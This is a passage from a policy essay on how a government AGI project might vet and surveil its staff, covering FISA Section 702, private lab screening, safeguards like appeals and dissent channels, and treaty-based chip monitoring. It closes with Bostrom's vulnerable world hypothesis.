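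The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) applies to wiretaps and other interceptions. Investigators normally need an order from a special court, which must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The court can't base that finding only on an American's speech or politics.

Congress made a major exception in 2008 with Section 702, which let agencies make American companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without an order for each target. Officials could target Wen's parents if they expected to learn something about the Chinese government, even if they suspected neither parent of spying. The agencies would then have her parents' emails to her, and could later search the collection for Wen's name.

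Courts disagree about whether such a search requires a warrant. According to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April*, a 2019 appeals court opinion and a district judge's ruling in December 2024 supported the argument for a warrant, but the FISA court has rejected it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) adds that agencies could search the data to vet foreigners who wanted to travel to the United States. A Chinese researcher's visa application could therefore lead officials to read messages the government had collected for a different reason.

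Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, but collection under it didn't stop. The FISA court had approved another year of collection in March, and the law keeps existing approvals in force until they expire. The agencies can therefore continue until March 17, 2027, as Sledge reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). After that, they'll generally need a separate order for each target unless Congress acts. In early December, lawmakers were still arguing over whether to revive the section through the annual defense bill and whether to add a warrant requirement (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026).

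### When a company does the screening

The Constitution restricts governments, so a private lab wouldn't violate the First Amendment by firing someone for joining an organization it disapproved of. California protects employees' political activity, and discrimination law applies to companies too. But a lab's employees have no general right to a hearing, and the Privacy Act doesn't let them see what the lab's security team has written about them. The lab can also usually read anything on its own systems.

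Leaving AGI to private companies could therefore mean less due process for staff but also less harm when something goes wrong. A company can't tap an employee's home phone or jail her, and a researcher who loses her job at one lab can apply to another. But she might not find work at any of them if the labs shared the names of people they had rejected. In the 1950s, film studios kept suspected Communists out of work for years without needing an official to find them disloyal.

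A lab that screens people at the government's request is somewhere in between. I think the closest precedent is *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), in which the Supreme Court considered federal safety rules that required some drug and alcohol tests of railroad crews and allowed others.

 

The Court held that the Fourth Amendment applied even to the optional tests, because the government had encouraged them and wanted the results. It then upheld the tests as reasonable. If officials gave a lab their criteria and asked for the results, the lab's staff might have a constitutional claim, though they could easily lose it. If the lab designed the checks itself, they probably wouldn't have one.

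### Which safeguards have worked?

A government that wanted to keep its security measures inside the project would have several options.

| Safeguard | What it would mainly limit |
|---|---|
| Technical controls before personal ones | The need to look into people's private lives |
| A small cleared group | The number of people under scrutiny |
| Criteria tied to conduct | Drift toward judging beliefs and friendships |
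| A ban on reusing vetting files | New uses for old information |
| Independent appeal | Looser criteria, mistakes and retaliation |
| Protected channels for safety warnings | The use of clearances against critics |
| Published counts | Growth that outsiders can't see |
| An expiry date | Programs that outlast their purpose |

None of these would stop other employers from copying the project's methods, as Los Angeles County copied Truman's loyalty checks. Congress would have to ban the copying directly, as it banned most polygraph testing by private employers in 1988.

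Technical controls and keeping the vetted group small both have a fairly good record. Limits on outgoing data protect the weights whatever an employee believes, and the Energy Department cut its polygraph program by about 90% after reviewing more closely who needed testing. But the commissary case shows that officials can define sensitive jobs very broadly. Congress could cap the number of fully vetted positions, much as it sets the size of each armed service every year, so that managers who wanted more would have to ask for them in public.

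Courts have helped tie personnel criteria to conduct. In *Norton v. Macy* (1969), a federal appeals court ruled that NASA couldn't fire a budget analyst for alleged homosexual conduct without showing that it affected his work. The Civil Service Commission dropped its general ban on gay employees six years later.

Foreign influence is harder to deal with this way, because Wen's parents would be a risk even if she behaved perfectly. The project could still ask about them but refuse her access only if she did something wrong, such as hiding a contact. It would also need to let her report a threat against them without losing her job. Otherwise she'd have good reason to hide what security officers most need to know.

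A ban on reusing files can fail in an emergency. The government had promised to keep answers to the 1940 census confidential, but Congress lifted the protection in 1942. In 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, as Margo Anderson and William Seltzer reported in 2007. Deleting files soon after people leave would be safer than promising not to share them, though counterintelligence officers would lose records that sometimes help them identify a spy years later.

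Independent appeal exists in a limited form. Since Eisenhower's 1960 rules, a contractor's employee who is about to lose a clearance has usually been able to get a hearing, now before an administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals. The judges work for the Pentagon, however. The office has published its decisions, with names removed, for decades without any obvious harm to security. Britain has had a separate Security Vetting Appeals Panel since 1997, but the panel can only advise the department concerned, and job applicants can't use it.

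The 2025 revocations bypassed the usual process, so a stronger appeal body would need the power to overrule the president. The government would object. In Egan, the Supreme Court wrote that the president's authority over access to secrets comes mainly from the Constitution and doesn't depend on Congress. It's unclear how much of that authority Congress could give an outside panel.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel for technical staff in a government AGI project. Managers would have to resolve each complaint, not just record it, and a representative could speak for the dissenter to keep them anonymous. The law would protect staff who reasonably believed that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely, which is easier to show than the "substantial and specific danger" that contractors' employees currently have to prove. A board of technical experts, with authority from Congress,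 could stop the project from training a new model.

The State Department has had a dissent channel since 1971. In January 2017 about a thousand diplomats used it to oppose President Trump's travel ban, and his press secretary replied that they should "either get with the program or they can go". The dissent didn't persuade the administration, but a federal court blocked the ban that February. This suggests that the board's power to stop a training run matters more than the channel itself. Anonymity would also be hard to protect in an AI project, because if only five people had seen a worrying test result, their managers could guess who had complained.

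Published counts seem to have helped reduce the FBI's searches for Americans' information under Section 702. The intelligence agencies reported as many as 3.4 million of these searches in 2021 and about 5,500 in 2024. Part of the drop came from a new counting method, but much of the rest came from tighter rules, which critics could hardly have pressed for as effectively without a published count.

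Counts can also mislead, as Eisenhower's total of 2,200 "security risks" did. An AGI project should break its figures down by reason, and count people who withdrew as well as relatives and friends whose details it holds. If exact numbers would let a rival infer too much about its size, the project could publish ranges.

Section 702 also shows how expiry dates can work as a safeguard in practice. Congress kept extending the law until June 2026, when lawmakers missed the deadline for the first time in nearly two decades, according to States Newsroom's *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* (2026). Even then, collection could continue for nine months. The Congressional Research Service reports that two Senate committee chairs had already urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies look for substitutes and, "if necessary", draft an executive order to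 fill the gap.

Still, a deadline forces Congress to debate the law. The approaching expiry of another surveillance law helped end the NSA's bulk collection of phone records in 2015. Senator Ron Wyden, who wants a warrant requirement for Section 702, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform. Most postwar loyalty rules had no such deadline, and a rule for science fellows remained until 1988.

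### Could restraint help a more repressive state?

A government that limits vetting to protect its citizens' freedom could lose AGI to a state that cares much less about freedom. This is the best reply to the case against intrusive security. If AGI gives its owner a decisive advantage, a theft could expose far more people to far worse surveillance than any clearance system would. Katzke and Futerman describe the view that democracies should build superintelligence first to protect themselves from authoritarian states that would otherwise have it. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development, calls it essential to stop autocratic states from using AI to dominate the world.

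Listing the harms of vetting doesn't answer this reply, but the reply justifies a measure only if that measure makes theft less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that good technical controls and a small vetted group leave a 30% chance of theft, and that watching the whole staff and their friends would lower it to 25%. The extra surveillance is then justified by that 5-point reduction only if a theft would be at least 20 times as bad as the surveillance (1 / 0.05 = 20).

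Someone who fears a global dictatorship could easily accept that ratio. The estimate of five percentage points is much more doubtful, because the evidence that intrusive screening catches spies is weak. If the surveillance also drove good researchers to a rival, the benefit could be zero or negative, and no fear of dictatorship would justify it. The reply is much stronger for basic measures, such as checking where an applicant has lived and limiting who can copy the weights, because they intrude little on privacy and skipping them would be a serious risk.

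A theft would also leave the owner with its own copy, and the thief would still need enough chips to use the model widely, so the result might be closer to a tie than a defeat. A tie could still be dangerous, especially if the thief ignored safety problems that the original developers were trying to fix.

Intrusive security could also help a repressive government at home. If a president used loyalty screening to fill an AGI project with personal supporters, the project would lose many of the people who might refuse an illegal order. Advocates of strict security have to weigh this risk against the foreign threat. The risk is also a reason not to give any one official the power to remove researchers.

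### Would a halt mean watching chips or people?

If governments agreed not to build superintelligence, there would be no national project to protect, but they would still have to check that nobody was cheating. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants such an agreement, has published a draft treaty that would restrict some AI research. Most of the treaty's monitoring concerns chips.

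The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and put runs above 10²² under supervision. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost roughly half a million dollars in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations per second, so 16 of them running at 40% of that speed would need about five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. Someone with only a few chips at home couldn't do much alone, so inspectors would have little reason to investigate them.

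There is a good argument that watching chips intrudes less than watching people, because a few companies make nearly all advanced chips and inspectors can count machines without questioning anyone about their personal relationships. Katzke and Futerman add that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and wouldn't be integrated into the economy, the conditions under which arms inspections have worked before.

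Inspectors probably couldn't easily tell dangerous training from ordinary commercial use, because the same chips can train a dangerous model at night and answer customers' questions in the morning. They would have to learn something about what the chips were doing, which could expose customers' data. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips could save occasional snapshots of a model during training, which inspectors could use to check the run without seeing everything else on the machines.

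Better algorithms are a bigger problem. If the computing needed for a given performance kept halving every eight months, then in about four and a half years a training run at the treaty's upper limit would match one that uses 100 times as much computing today. A halt would probably slow that progress, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. But governments would eventually have to restrict the research or lower the limit, which would affect more computer owners.

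To check compliance with its research limits, the draft treaty suggests interviewing researchers and placing auditors inside some organizations, and it calls for protecting whistleblowers. These measures could affect more people than an AGI project would employ, because they would apply to a whole field. But they would require much less information about each person than a clearance does, since an inspector needs to know what a researcher is working on and has no obvious need to know about her finances or family. However, each country would police its own scientists, and a repressive government could use the treaty as an excuse to watch them closely.

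### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a much more extreme form of monitoring in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but one could be a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. He imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear explosion by baking sand in a microwave oven. Cities wouldn't last long in that world even if only one person in a million wanted to cause an explosion.

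Ordinary policing would fail in that world because it mostly acts after a crime. Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behavior, and officers step in when it finds some. He says a civilization might need this if it drew such a ball, but he warns that it could enable tyranny and does not recommend building it now.

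Whether AI fits the argument depends on how many people could build or run a dangerous system. As long as that takes thousands of chips, governments can monitor the chips. If a laptop were enough, the treaty's limits would stop working and Bostrom's scenario would become relevant.

Critics object that the panopticon could itself be the catastrophe. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that better surveillance and a world government could make a totalitarian regime permanent, because it would have no foreign rivals and could find dissidents early. He gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. Both his figure and any estimate of the chance of a black ball are guesses.

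The urn is also misleading in one respect, because inventions affect each other. A vaccine can make a virus less dangerous, and AI that finds weaknesses in software can help repair them. A government that treated every discovery as a possible black ball would have reason to watch everyone indefinitely, even if none ever appeared.
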